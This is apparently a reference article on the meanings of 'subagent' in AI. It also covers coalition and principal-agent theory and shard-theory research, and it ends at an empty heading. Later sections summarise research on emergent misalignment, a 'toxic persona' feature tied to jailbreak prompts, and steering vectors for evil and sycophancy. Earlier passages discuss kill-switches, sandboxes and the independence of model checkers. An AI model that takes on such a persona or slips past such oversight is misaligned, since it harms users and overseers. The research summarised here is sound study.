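# Three things called a subagent in AI: value fragments, mixture-of-experts modules and prompted instances

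## What do people mean when they call part of an AI system a subagent?

In writing about AI, a subagent is a part of a system that the writer treats as an agent with its own task or goal, within a larger agent that also has one. The word has at least three uses. Some researchers use it for values that a single neural network acquires in training. Others use it for the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, which are blocks of the network that are active for some pieces of text and idle for the rest. Software companies use it for extra copies of a model that a program starts to do part of a job.

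Suppose an engineer reports that "the system's subagents disagreed". She could mean any of three things, and any one of them could be true of the system while the others are false. If she means learned values, she is claiming that two influences inside one network pushed its next action in different directions, and she would have to take measurements inside the network to check. If she means experts, she has said almost nothing, because experts working on the same piece of text nearly always produce different numbers, which the network routinely adds together. If she means copies of a model, she is claiming that two runs wrote incompatible things, such as that the bug is in the login code and that it is in the database, and anyone can check this by reading the log.

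### What happens when a language model runs

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. The calculation runs in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using its own weights and produces a new list. A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a long answer takes thousands of runs.

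For most of training, a program feeds the network existing text and shifts its weights slightly each time to make the token that actually came next more likely. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an exchange that the Alignment Forum reproduces in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Alex Turner says that reward chisels decision-making circuitry into the AI. He treats what that circuitry then favours as a separate matter, and rejects the view that rewarding a network amounts to telling it what to want. Once training ends, developers normally leave the weights alone, and all the model's users share the same weights.

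The text differs from user to user. The prompt is the text that a run starts from, including any standing instructions. The context is everything the model takes as input at a given step: the prompt, later messages, the contents of files it has opened and its own output so far. An instance is one run of a model with its own prompt and context. A hundred instances can run at once on identical weights, but none has access to another's context unless the scaffold passes text between them. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that starts instances, passes messages and gives them tools, such as the ability to edit a file. Companies that sell such systems usually use "agent" to mean a language model with tools that let it change something outside its own context. *Agents for the Agent* (Ball, 2025) defines the word this way for the coding product Amp.

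### Shards, experts and instances

A shard is a learned influence on decisions inside one network or brain, active in some contexts and not in others. The term comes from shard theory, which Turner helped to develop. His example is a small network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the network learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner. Turner argues that researchers can use the history of reinforcement to predict which goal will be active in a given maze, depending on whether the cheese is near that corner. He also argues that each goal consists of smaller circuits, "subshards", which an experimenter can alter separately, and reports that interventions on two different channels of the network had different effects. His team was looking for shards, and he thinks they found them.

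In an ordinary language model, each layer contains a feed-forward block, a set of calculations that the network applies to every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several such blocks, called experts, side by side in a layer. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Mixtral 8x7B, a model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token. Engineers use this design because a model can hold many weights while computing with only a fraction of them for each token. The name "expert" is misleading, because the block has no prompt, sends no messages, and finishes its work on one token before the model produces the next.

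Most programmers now first meet the term in its commercial use. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". If a user wants a new feature in a large program, for example, the main instance may need to find out how an existing service handles logins. Reading the relevant files would clutter its context for the rest of the session, so it gives the task to a subagent, which reads them in its own context and sends back only a summary. Users can give each kind of subagent its own instructions, tools and permissions, and by default a user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it. One built-in type, Explore, can search and read files but has no tools for writing or editing them. Subagents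 can start further subagents, down to a fixed depth. Most subagents cannot ask the user questions, because Claude Code removes the tool for doing so.

People describe this arrangement in different ways, though the arrangement itself varies less. In 2025 Anthropic called its subagents "pre-configured AI personalities". It now calls them specialized assistants in its documentation, and has also compared them to browser tabs. Ball classes them as tools, since the main agent starts one the same way it runs a terminal command. Willison (2025), in *7 posts tagged “sub-agents”*, describes a subagent most plainly, as a separate agent with a fresh context that solves a single problem and returns the answer to its parent. Readers will expect quite different things from a "personality" and a "tool", but both words here refer to a model call with a clean context.

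Even within this use, "subagent" can mean either a stored definition or a single run of it. A Claude Code subagent is defined in a text file that holds a name, a description and a prompt. The file may last for years and be used in many projects, while each run that Claude Code starts from it belongs to a single session. When someone says that "the reviewer subagent" has a certain habit, the habit could come from the file, the model's weights or the context of one run.

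| Kind | Where it is | How long it lasts | What it shares with the others | Who or what created it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shard | Spread through the weights of one network | As long as the weights stay the same, though it is active only in some contexts | The network, its input, and possibly some of the same weights | Training, with no one designing it |
| Expert | One block of weights within one layer | As long as the model, though it works on one token at a time | The layer's input, the router and the rest of the network | Engineers chose the number and size; training set the weights |
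| Instance | A running process with its own context | Until its task or the session ends | Usually the weights, often the files it works on | Another instance or the scaffold, from a prompt that a person or a model wrote |

The last column matters most for what follows. A person or a system starts an instance to do a particular job. Nobody starts a shard, and although people design experts, they don't assign them particular jobs.

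In a fourth use of the word, a subagent is part of a mathematical description of a system's choices, not a physical part of the system. *Why Subagents?*, a post on LessWrong (a discussion forum where much of this literature appears), considers systems that will trade neither A for B nor B for A. Such a system can be described as a committee. Each member has its own utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and vetoes any change that would lower its score. The post's example, about pizza, needs two members. Here "the subagents disagreed" means only that the system kept what it had. This committee representation gives no reason to expect separate members inside the system.

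### The dispute over the word

The clearest discussion of this confusion is under *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a LessWrong post by plex about why some goals behave only as means to others. For example, a process might have the goal of getting caffeine, settle on coffee and start a second process to fetch some. If the coffee machine is broken and the first process switches to tea, it would be a serious problem if the second kept pursuing coffee and made the person go to a café. So plex expects minds to have developed ways of managing the processes they start, including sandboxes, kill-switches and the expectation of punishment. For the thing being managed, plex uses the phrase "shard of cognition/search process/subagent".

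A commenter who liked the post objected to exactly this. "Subagent", the commenter wrote, is "quite conflated": sometimes it means the constituent parts of a group actor, sometimes a process to which someone has delegated a task, sometimes one of several personas in a reasoning scheme, and there may be other cases. "Agent" fared no better, and "shard" got an "ehhh", as a coinage without a settled meaning. The commenter proposed replacements:

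- "delegate" for a system that someone creates or conditions to go and do a particular thing, with "delegate agent" for one with a good deal of autonomy and "delegate process" for something more mechanical
- "subprocess" for a local search or computation that does not itself act on the world
- "principal" for whoever does the delegating

"Subagent" would then be free for the constituents of a group actor, though the commenter doubted that this usage could win.

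plex declined the offer. The reply was that the post used "agent" in the sense of *Discovering Agents*, a DeepMind paper that counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour were its actions to affect the world differently, and "subagent" in the sense of *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of LessWrong posts that treats a human mind as a collection of parts with partly separate goals. These, plex wrote, are crisp abstractions that take various forms, and so there is no jumble of different things to sort out.

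Plex's side has some support, because at least some of the conflation is deliberate and rests on a theory. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical treatment of agency, describes one kind of subagent as what remains of an agent after it has promised not to take some action, since it now has fewer options. The post argues that this and a second notion of subagent are best seen as special cases of one simple concept, and it offers the simplicity of the shared definition as partial support. Its author also used "subagent" in the titles of two sections in early drafts of a series called *Embedded Agency*, one about keeping a system's internal parts in line with the whole and the other about handing work over to another agent. Those two topics nearly match the commenter's split between constituents and delegates.

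But a crisp definition does not settle which objects meet it. The coffee problem, which the post was asking about, has a different answer for each kind of part. In Claude Code, the scaffold can end a subagent's run at any point. The problem cannot arise for an expert, because none of its work on one token is left for it to pursue on the next. With a shard, nobody knows whether the network contains anything that starts it or could stop it. Another commenter in the same thread, who had spent a couple of decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, thought plex's picture was mostly wrong even for human brains, from which it comes. In that commenter's view, goals compete for a person's attention but do not scheme against one another. For anyone who wants to apply evidence from one case to another, the commenter who asked for more words had the stronger argument.

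The proposed vocabulary doesn't match the three kinds exactly either. Claude Code, the best-known product to use the word "subagent", uses it for what the commenter wanted to call delegates instead. Shards could fit the constituent sense, if they exist as Turner describes them. An expert is at most a subprocess. The personas are a further case, in which one instance writes in turn as, say, a lawyer and an economist. They share a context, so all of the reasoning written in one voice is available when the instance writes in the other.

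The "agent" in "subagent" is also ambiguous. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The word agent is ambiguous* points out that the agent in the phrase "principal-agent problem" is supposed to work only for the principal, and the problem starts when the agent pursues its own aims. On LessWrong, "agentic" tends to mean effective at carrying out values, no matter whose. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, who studied obedience, used the same adjective for people who defer to authority. Calling an instance a subagent can therefore suggest either that it follows instructions or that it has its own aims and may not follow them.

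The word "subagent" matters because people draw conclusions from it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo holds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that they apply at every size from the parts of a mind to a whole society, so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve work on AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the economics of principals and agents and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks for people. That arrangement at least resembles one person acting for another. Ngo's claim is much broader, and how far it holds depends on what the parts are like.

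The meaning of "subagent" matters most when the question is whether a composite agent, a system described as one agent but made up of several, will try to gain power. plex's post ends by forecasting that AI systems under loose management will tend to outmanoeuvre those under close management, and that the resulting race will destroy much that humans value unless researchers solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the intended goals). A reader replied that a junior specialist in a company may know more about a vital system than any manager does, and that markets and democracies are also ways of organising agents. plex answered that these too involve management or selection for trust. Both used human institutions to argue about AI without saying which kind of part they meant. Parties to a human coalition have different aims and act together because each expects to gain, so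 findings about coalitions rest on the assumption that members have aims and can refuse. A mixture-of-experts module can't refuse in the way a minister can by leaving a government; once the router selects it, it multiplies its numbers and passes on the result.

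## What must be true of the members before findings about human coalitions apply?

Research on human institutions offers several models of what happens when the parts of an organisation want different things. An organisation changes little when several players must all consent to any change. A government office can end up with too large a budget when it knows its own costs and the legislature that funds it does not. Parties that govern together may each spend on their own supporters and leave most of the bill to everyone else. These results differ, and each depends on what the members are like, so knowing that an AI system has subagents isn't enough to conclude that it will behave like an institution.

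### Vetoes and the difficulty of change

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) distinguishes those that a constitution names, such as the President, House and Senate in the United States, from the parties in a coalition government. He expects large changes to become impossible when there are many veto players, their views are far apart and each is internally united.

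Suppose three parties govern together and the law gives workers 7 weeks of paid holiday. The parties' ideal points, the outcomes they like best, are 2, 5 and 8 weeks, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. The party at 8 is one week away from the present law, so it will accept only a change to between 7 and 9 weeks. The party at 5 will accept only a change to between 3 and 7, and the party at 2 will accept any number below 7. No change satisfies all three, so the law stays at 7.

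If the party at 8 is removed and the other two still have a majority, any point between 3 and 7 beats the status quo. Which one wins depends on who makes the proposal. The party at 5 would propose 5. If the party at 2 could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would propose slightly more than 3, which the party at 5 would barely prefer to 7.

Removing the party at 5 instead would have changed nothing, because the other two would still block each other. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls such a player "absorbed": its veto adds nothing because its position lies between those of the others. Counting vetoes can therefore mislead. The starting point also matters. If the law gave 10 weeks, all three parties would accept anything between 6 and 10. The committee in *Why Subagents?* follows the same rule, with utility functions in place of distances on a line.

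In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He identified 75 significant laws and found that governments whose veto players were further apart ideologically passed fewer of them. When he analysed types of government separately, however, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left.

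Seventy-five laws is a small sample for fifteen countries and several types of government. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, built a much larger dataset by coding more than 1,000 periodical country reports. It covers about 5,600 reforms of welfare, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 countries over twenty years. Across all governments, they found no effect of the distance between coalition parties on the number of reforms. In minimal winning cabinets, however, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year to 14 as that distance went from its lowest to its highest value.

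Critics of the theory mainly dispute who has a veto. Tsebelis counts every party in a government because ignoring a partner has political costs even when its votes are unnecessary. Critics whom Angelova and colleagues discuss reply that a small surplus party has little to gain by resigning and can't bring the government down if it does. A minority government also needs votes from opposition parties, which Tsebelis leaves out. The larger dataset supports the critics, since the effect appears only where the governing parties are both necessary and sufficient for a majority. But the theory holds in those cases, and Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, also found that veto players limited ministers' ability to reform labour markets in 20 democracies.

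### Bureaus that ask for too much

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that the head of a government bureau will try to make its budget as large as possible, because the head's salary, reputation, power and patronage mostly rise with the budget. The legislature knows roughly what the bureau's service is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what the service costs, and it offers a fixed amount of service for a fixed budget.

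For example, a legislature might fund a bureau that inspects bridges. One inspection team is worth 9 million a year to the legislature, two are worth 16 million, three 21 million and four 24 million. Each team costs 6 million, so the legislature does best with two, which are worth 4 million more than they cost. But the bureau can offer four teams for 24 million. If the legislature doesn't know the cost and must take the offer or go without inspections, it has no reason to refuse, and it pays for twice as many teams as it should. Niskanen's algebra gives the same doubling under similar assumptions.

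School budgets in Oregon tested the take-it-or-leave-it part. School boards proposed a budget, and if local voters rejected it, spending fell back to a limit fixed by law. In some districts that limit was too low to keep the schools running. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982), estimated that budgets in those districts were about 16 to 44 per cent above what the voter in the middle wanted. Their result supports the claim that an office can exploit control over the only offer, but it is much weaker evidence about hidden costs.

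Patrick Dunleavy attacked the assumption about motives. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he pointed out that a senior official who fights for a bigger budget does the work, but the whole office shares the gain. Much of the money may also go to pensioners or contractors without benefiting the official. He thought senior officials would rather run a small, high-status unit close to ministers and hand the routine work to someone else. An official who follows this strategy, which Dunleavy called bureau-shaping, might welcome a budget cut.

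In *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), André Blais and Stéphane Dion found good support for the claim that officials ask for larger budgets, but weaker support for the claims that they gain personally from them or get their way with politicians. In the same volume, Niskanen gave up his assumption that bureaus maximise their total budget. He now thought they seek the part they can spend as they like, which is the difference between what they receive and the least the service could cost. So even if a member has its own aim and private information, an outsider can predict its behaviour wrongly by guessing the wrong aim.

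### Coalitions that share a bill

In *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (1981), Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen considered a legislature in which each member represents a district. A new harbour benefits one district, but taxpayers in every district pay for it. With a hundred equal districts, the harbour's own district pays 1 per cent of the cost, so its representative wants a far bigger harbour than would make sense for the country.

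In Bawn and Rosenbluth (2006), in *Short versus Long Coalitions*, the same reasoning applies to parties. Their example has five groups of equal size, each with its own project. A project of size *x* gives its group a benefit of *x* and costs *x*², which all five groups share equally. If a group could decide alone, it would choose a project of size 2.5, the point at which a little more benefit costs that group exactly as much as it gains. Three of the groups form a majority, and the only thing that varies is how many parties represent them:

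| Who represents the three governing groups | Size of each project | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 0.83 | 2.1 |
| Two parties, one of them representing two groups | 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Three parties | 2.5 | 18.75 |

A single party counts the costs to all three groups when it sets the size of each project, while a party that represents one group counts only the costs to that group. With three parties, each governing group receives a benefit of 2.5 and pays 3.75, so all of them would be better off with no projects. None would gain by cutting its own project, because it would lose more in benefit than its share of the saving.

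Bawn and Rosenbluth tested the prediction on yearly data from 17 European countries between 1970 and 1998, controlling for the previous year's spending, economic conditions and the number of parties in the legislature. Each additional party in government raised public spending by close to half a percentage point of GDP. Public spending in these countries averaged about 46 per cent of GDP, so the effect is modest in any one year, though part of each year's increase carries over into the next. The number of parties in the legislature made little difference once they controlled for the number in government.

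Veto theory predicts instead that these coalitions will find it hard to raise or cut spending if every partner can block a change. Tsebelis expects countries with many veto players to keep the deficits they are used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. *Public Spending, Public Deficits and Government Coalitions* (Blais, Kim and Foucault, 2010) tests the two theories against each other using data from 32 parliamentary democracies. It estimates that a single-party government spends about 27 per cent of GDP after the largest deficit in the sample and 36 per cent after the largest surplus, while a four-party coalition spends about 31 per cent in both cases. Coalitions spent more than single parties after a deficit because they failed to cut spending, and less after a surplus because they failed to raise it.

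This is a serious objection to Bawn and Rosenbluth, because about 70 per cent of the cases in their sample were deficit years, when both theories predict that coalitions will spend more. But when Blais and colleagues looked only at members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the effect of the number of parties no longer differed significantly between deficit and surplus years, although the effect of ideological distance still did. All 17 of Bawn and Rosenbluth's countries are in western Europe, so their result may hold for the countries they studied. The veto account fits better when coalitions are measured by the ideological distance between partners, which is also what should matter under that theory.

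### Six conditions

The models above make many assumptions about the members, and six conditions cover most of them: an aim of one's own, private information, the power to refuse, the ability to make agreements, a stake in the future, and independence. The list is this reference's synthesis. None of the works discussed here proposes it, and none of their results needs all six conditions.

A member has an aim of its own if some outcomes suit it better than others, and these can differ from the outcomes that suit the whole. Every result above fails without such aims. If all three parties in the holiday example wanted 5 weeks, each would accept anything between 3 and 7, and their three vetoes would have the same effect as one. A bureau chief who wanted only what the legislature wanted would ask for two inspection teams. Parties that cared equally about all five groups would not build projects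 that left the country worse off.

Only Niskanen's result depends on private information, meaning something relevant that one member knows and the others don't. A legislature that knew the price of a team could counter the bureau's offer with 12 million for two teams. In the holiday example, the law doesn't change even if everyone knows everyone else's position.

The power to refuse is the ability to withhold something that the others need. Coalition governments offer unusually good evidence on it because some governing parties have this power and others do not. A surplus party in an oversized coalition has a programme, ministers and voters, just like its partners, but they don't need its votes for a majority. Angelova and colleagues found that disagreement reduced the number of reforms only in cabinets where every party's votes were necessary, so having different aims was not enough. The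 comparison is imperfect because they grouped oversized coalitions with minority governments, and a party may have influence that a count of reforms doesn't capture. The power to refuse also matters for coalition spending, since a party whose partners don't need it would have trouble insisting on its project.

Findings about coalitions differ in whether they assume that members can make deals. The coalition in Bawn and Rosenbluth depends on a deal in which each party lets the others control the policies they care about most. If the parties couldn't rely on one another to keep it, none would have a reason to vote for its partners' projects. The veto result holds only if such deals are rare. Suppose the party at 2 offered to let the party at 8 choose the education minister in return for accepting 6 weeks of holiday. The party at 8 might well accept, which would end the deadlock. Tsebelis leaves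 trades like this out of his theory because they would make almost any outcome acceptable to everyone. A prediction of deadlock among the parts of a system is therefore weaker if the parts can bargain across issues.

A member has a stake in the future if what happens later matters to it now. Governing parties will compete at the next election, so each wants something to show its supporters. A party that expected to dissolve tomorrow would have no such reason to insist on its project, and its partners would have little reason to trust its promises. A stake in the future can also restrain spending. In *Legislative Spending Bias, Fragmentation of Fiscal Power and Electoral Accountability*, Vlaicu (2008) argues that dividing power over the agenda makes each office worth less to its holder, so voters have less control over the people who set the agenda. By this argument, overspending can occur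 even when nobody can direct the benefits to a particular group. The simplest veto model doesn't require a stake in the future, because three parties who vote once and never meet again still can't move the law from 7.

Independence means that one member's choices are not simply a consequence of another's, or of something that controls them both. If the leader of the party at 2 secretly gave orders to the party at 8, there would still be three formal vetoes, but the holiday law would change the next day. Tsebelis would likewise count one veto player in the United States instead of three if American parties were disciplined and one of them held the House, the Senate and the presidency. In France, President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing majority, which then had to pass them through parliament as laws. A president from the same majority would have had the same formal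 power, but it would have made no difference. The spending result also requires independence, because three parties with a single leadership would weigh costs as one party does.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

Principal-agent theory needs the fewest of these conditions. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something else. For example, a mechanic can see that a noisy car needs a 50-pound repair, but the owner can't tell whether it needs a 400-pound one, and the mechanic would like to earn 400. Economists call this hidden information and distinguish it from hidden action, such as whether the mechanic spent three hours on the job. Niskanen's bureau is a special case in which the legislature is the principal.

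An agent needs only an aim of its own and private information to create a principal-agent problem. A mechanic with both can overcharge a customer without having colleagues, a veto or long-term plans. In the usual formal version, the agent can also turn the job down, which determines the least the principal must pay, but a mechanic forced to take every job could still overcharge.

| Condition | Vetoes block change | A bureau gets too large a budget | A multi-party cabinet spends more | An agent departs from what the principal wants |
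|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aim of its own | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Private information | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Power to refuse | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Ability to make agreements | Must be limited | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| A stake in the future | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Independence | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

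This is probably why the theory is so easy to apply to new settings, including the AI systems that Kolt writes about. An instance has private information if it has read files that its orchestrator (the instance that gave it the task) has not, whatever one thinks about its aims.

An agent with several principals can have more freedom than an agent with one. Tsebelis argues that officials and judges gain room to act when the veto players above them disagree. If three parties want 2, 5 and 8 weeks of holiday, a court could safely interpret the holiday law to mean any number of weeks from 2 to 8, because the three would never all agree to correct it. His example is the European Court of Justice, which pushed European integration forward while new legislation required every government's consent, and became less active after governments began to decide by qualified majority. The political scientist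 Terry Moe expects principals to try to prevent such freedom by writing detailed rules in advance, but they have to agree on the rules first.

The standard remedies depend on more conditions than the problem does. Paying for results works if the agent wants the payment. The threat of losing future business works on a mechanic only if the mechanic expects to stay in business. A second opinion helps if the second mechanic judges the car independently and has no arrangement with the first. When an orchestrator asks another copy of the same model to check an instance's work, the check also depends on that independence.

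## Do the values inside one network act like parties to a negotiation?

Shard theory is an account of how people and trained networks come to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner applied it to people in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using a baby learning to like juice as their main example. They think that a mind picks up many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, through reward. These pull in different directions when the mind makes a plan, which Pope and Turner compare to bidding. Others have gone further and described shards as having vetoes, forming coalitions and scheming against each other.

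### How a baby comes to want juice

A newborn moves more or less at random. When some juice happens to reach its tongue, the taste of sugar sets off an inborn reward signal. The signal strengthens the computations that ran just before, such as one that moves the hand towards a juice pouch in the middle of the visual field. The next time a pouch appears there, that computation is more likely to run. The signal is crude, so it also strengthens computations that had nothing to do with the juice, such as one that twitches the foot. *Shard Theory*, an overview by David Udell, explains that later rewards don't keep strengthening most of these because they don't reliably lead to more juice.

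Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear next. From this it builds a world model, an internal picture of what exists, where it is and what causes what. Once the grabbing habit is connected to that picture, the baby can turn round for a pouch it remembers but can't see. Pope and Turner call the result a juice-shard. The shard's target is the juice in the world model, not the reward signal that produced the shard.

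The baby acquires other shards too, perhaps including one for being near familiar adults. If the juice is in the kitchen and the baby's grandmother is in the garden, the baby needs a single plan for where to go. Pope and Turner say that each active shard bids, meaning that it acts in ways that made its favoured kind of plan more likely in the past. For example, a juice-shard might bring up a memory of drinking juice. The theory doesn't specify what a bid physically consists of or how the brain combines bids.

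One reader saw a resemblance to the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes separate regions for fleeing, mating and tracking prey that send signals to a structure called the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles and holds back the rest. Nothing in that arrangement corresponds to an offer or a concession.

On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that values affect both which plans occur to a person and how she ranks them. Someone who wants to get her mother out of a burning building thinks of the fire brigade. She doesn't have to consider and reject a plan in which the building explodes and throws her mother's body clear. In a parliament, the first effect would be like setting the agenda and the second like voting on it. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked how to tell a value from a mere habit of thought, Pope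 relied largely on whether the person and those around her endorse it. If he is right, a complete map of a person's brain wouldn't be enough to count her values.

Pope and Turner also caution that shards are not discrete subagents with their own world models and mental workspaces. They estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, but it doesn't compare different ways of warming the room, and it can't accept a cold room one day in return for a warm room the next.

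Udell allows large shards to be much cleverer. In his example, someone turns down a prestigious law school because she expects it to strengthen a selfish streak she dislikes. He explains that her other shards steer away from the school now, "while they still have a veto". Similarly, a coalition of shards might keep an alcoholic shard in check by avoiding bars, until the sight of a drink activates the alcoholic shard and it takes over. He thinks that if shards negotiated perfectly, the person would behave roughly like a single agent pursuing a blend of the shards' aims. These examples reinterpret familiar facts about people, and Udell himself wrote that the theory would probably not succeed.

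### Does each shard have its own picture of the world?

A reader of the original post asked whether the disclaimer meant only that shards share parts of one world model, or that even a complicated shard with distant goals, such as making money on the stock market, isn't an agent. One of the theory's proponents guessed that even the most advanced shards lack private world models that they could use in isolation from the rest, and said the disclaimer was mainly meant to stop readers from imagining a collection of homunculi.

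Another commenter disagreed. Some kinds of therapy ask people to talk to different "parts" of themselves, and these parts often seem to have different beliefs. Psychologists also know that people remember bad things more easily when they are upset. The commenter then drew on a proposal by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy that a person choosing between, say, an apple and a chocolate bar retrieves memories of how each tasted and how she felt afterwards. These memories sit in physically separate networks and have to take turns, because only a few pathways lead to the neurons that add up the evidence, so the choice takes time. The commenter argued that each memory network is a small world model that counts for or against some action. A child's memory that juice tastes sweet contains nothing about the occasions when adults taught the child to say "thank you". Shards would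 then just be separate world models.

The argument shows how one brain could hold information that isn't available everywhere in it. But it gives shards private world models by making them very small. A memory that juice is sweet contains something other memories lack. That is very different from a bureau that knows its costs and can quote a false price. Udell treats this privacy as a matter of degree. Shards are circuits in one network, so they can share the machinery that recognises things or have some of their own. The more they share, the closer they come to having a single world model.

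### Can't anyone cut a policy into fragments?

A critic who had summarised the theory at length agreed that agents contain fragments of policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, but he didn't think this told him much, because almost any policy can be divided that way. A chess program that maximises a single score still has a tendency to protect its queen and another to castle early, and nobody would conclude that it has a queen-shard and a castling-shard with different aims. He doubted the further claim that the fragments have different aims. He also pointed out that there was no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

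Shard theorists answer that the theory rules out some behavior, because a shard should be active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. In experiments on obedience, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Under the theory, they did so because similar situations had strengthened their habits of deference. The theory would have trouble explaining people who became unusually deferential around chihuahuas. Turner also responded to the complaint that shard theorists had merely renamed the common view of networks as bundles of rules of thumb. He said he expected interlocking rules from which intelligence is gradually built, not a collection of shallow ones.

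This answers the objection that a shard can explain anything. It gives weaker support to the claim about separate aims, since a single agent that had learned when obedience brings rewards would also ignore the chihuahua. A trained network is a better test of the theory than a person, because experimenters know what it was rewarded for and can alter its internals.

### A mouse with two destinations

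Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network behind Turner's example of the mouse and the cheese. They took about 5,000 mazes with the cheese away from its usual place at the top right and looked at the square where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting that the mouse would choose the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors.

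The straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese is the most informative of those distances, because it helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. An agent weighing the cheese against the effort of reaching it would count only the steps. This network seems to respond to cheese that is visually close, much as shard theory would predict. The rest of the pattern is weaker evidence for the theory, because a single preference that gave some weight to both destinations would also send the mouse to different places in different mazes.

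Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and in 11 of them high values marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the contents of these 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to a new part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers didn't find.

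This is good evidence that the network contains an adjustable target, but weaker evidence that it contains two parties. The team identified machinery for the cheese but none for the corner, and a mouse with only one aim would also need to represent where the cheese is. The cheese machinery was spread over at least 11 channels, with no clear boundary between shards. The mouse often went to the corner instead of the cheese, but nothing in the experiments suggests a reason other than the corner's pull being stronger.

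### Characters inside a language model

The maze network has 3.5 million weights and performs one task. Since 2025, research on language models has concentrated on personas, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that go with a certain character or trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how one group found "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, the group took the difference between the model's activity when prompted to show the trait and its activity when prompted to suppress it. Adding the evil vector to the model's activity made its answers malicious, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

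The interest in personas comes partly from emergent misalignment. A model trained further on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. The usual explanation is that the training strengthens a persona the model already had, rather than teaching it many separate bad habits.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for such a persona in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into a small number of active features. The feature that best steered the model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts written to get round the model's safety training by changing its understanding of the character it was playing. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a simulated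 character with consistent traits rather than a single trait, and called it the "toxic persona".

Later work repeated the result on other models and looked into where the personas come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four openly available models before and after harmful training. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the evil vector through the stage when a model learns to predict text. Most of the change came early, including a growth in sadism at the beginning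 as the persona's content changed.

These origins make it hard to count personas as shards. The juice-shard exists because something rewarded the baby for getting juice, but a model seems to acquire a villain persona by learning to predict stories about villains, before anyone rewards it for a task. Later training can make that persona more or less prominent. In shard theory, prediction helps build the world model, and perhaps the theory could be extended to characters, but the experiments don't confirm its account of how values form.

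These studies also provide little evidence about bargaining. When researchers turn up the toxic persona, the whole model's answers change, as if one persona had replaced another. The researchers didn't observe two personas that were active together and wanted different things. It isn't even clear that a persona wants anything in particular. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps the characters a model can play, describes its map as capturing broad archetypes and leaves profiles of preferences and values to future work.

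### When trained values conflict

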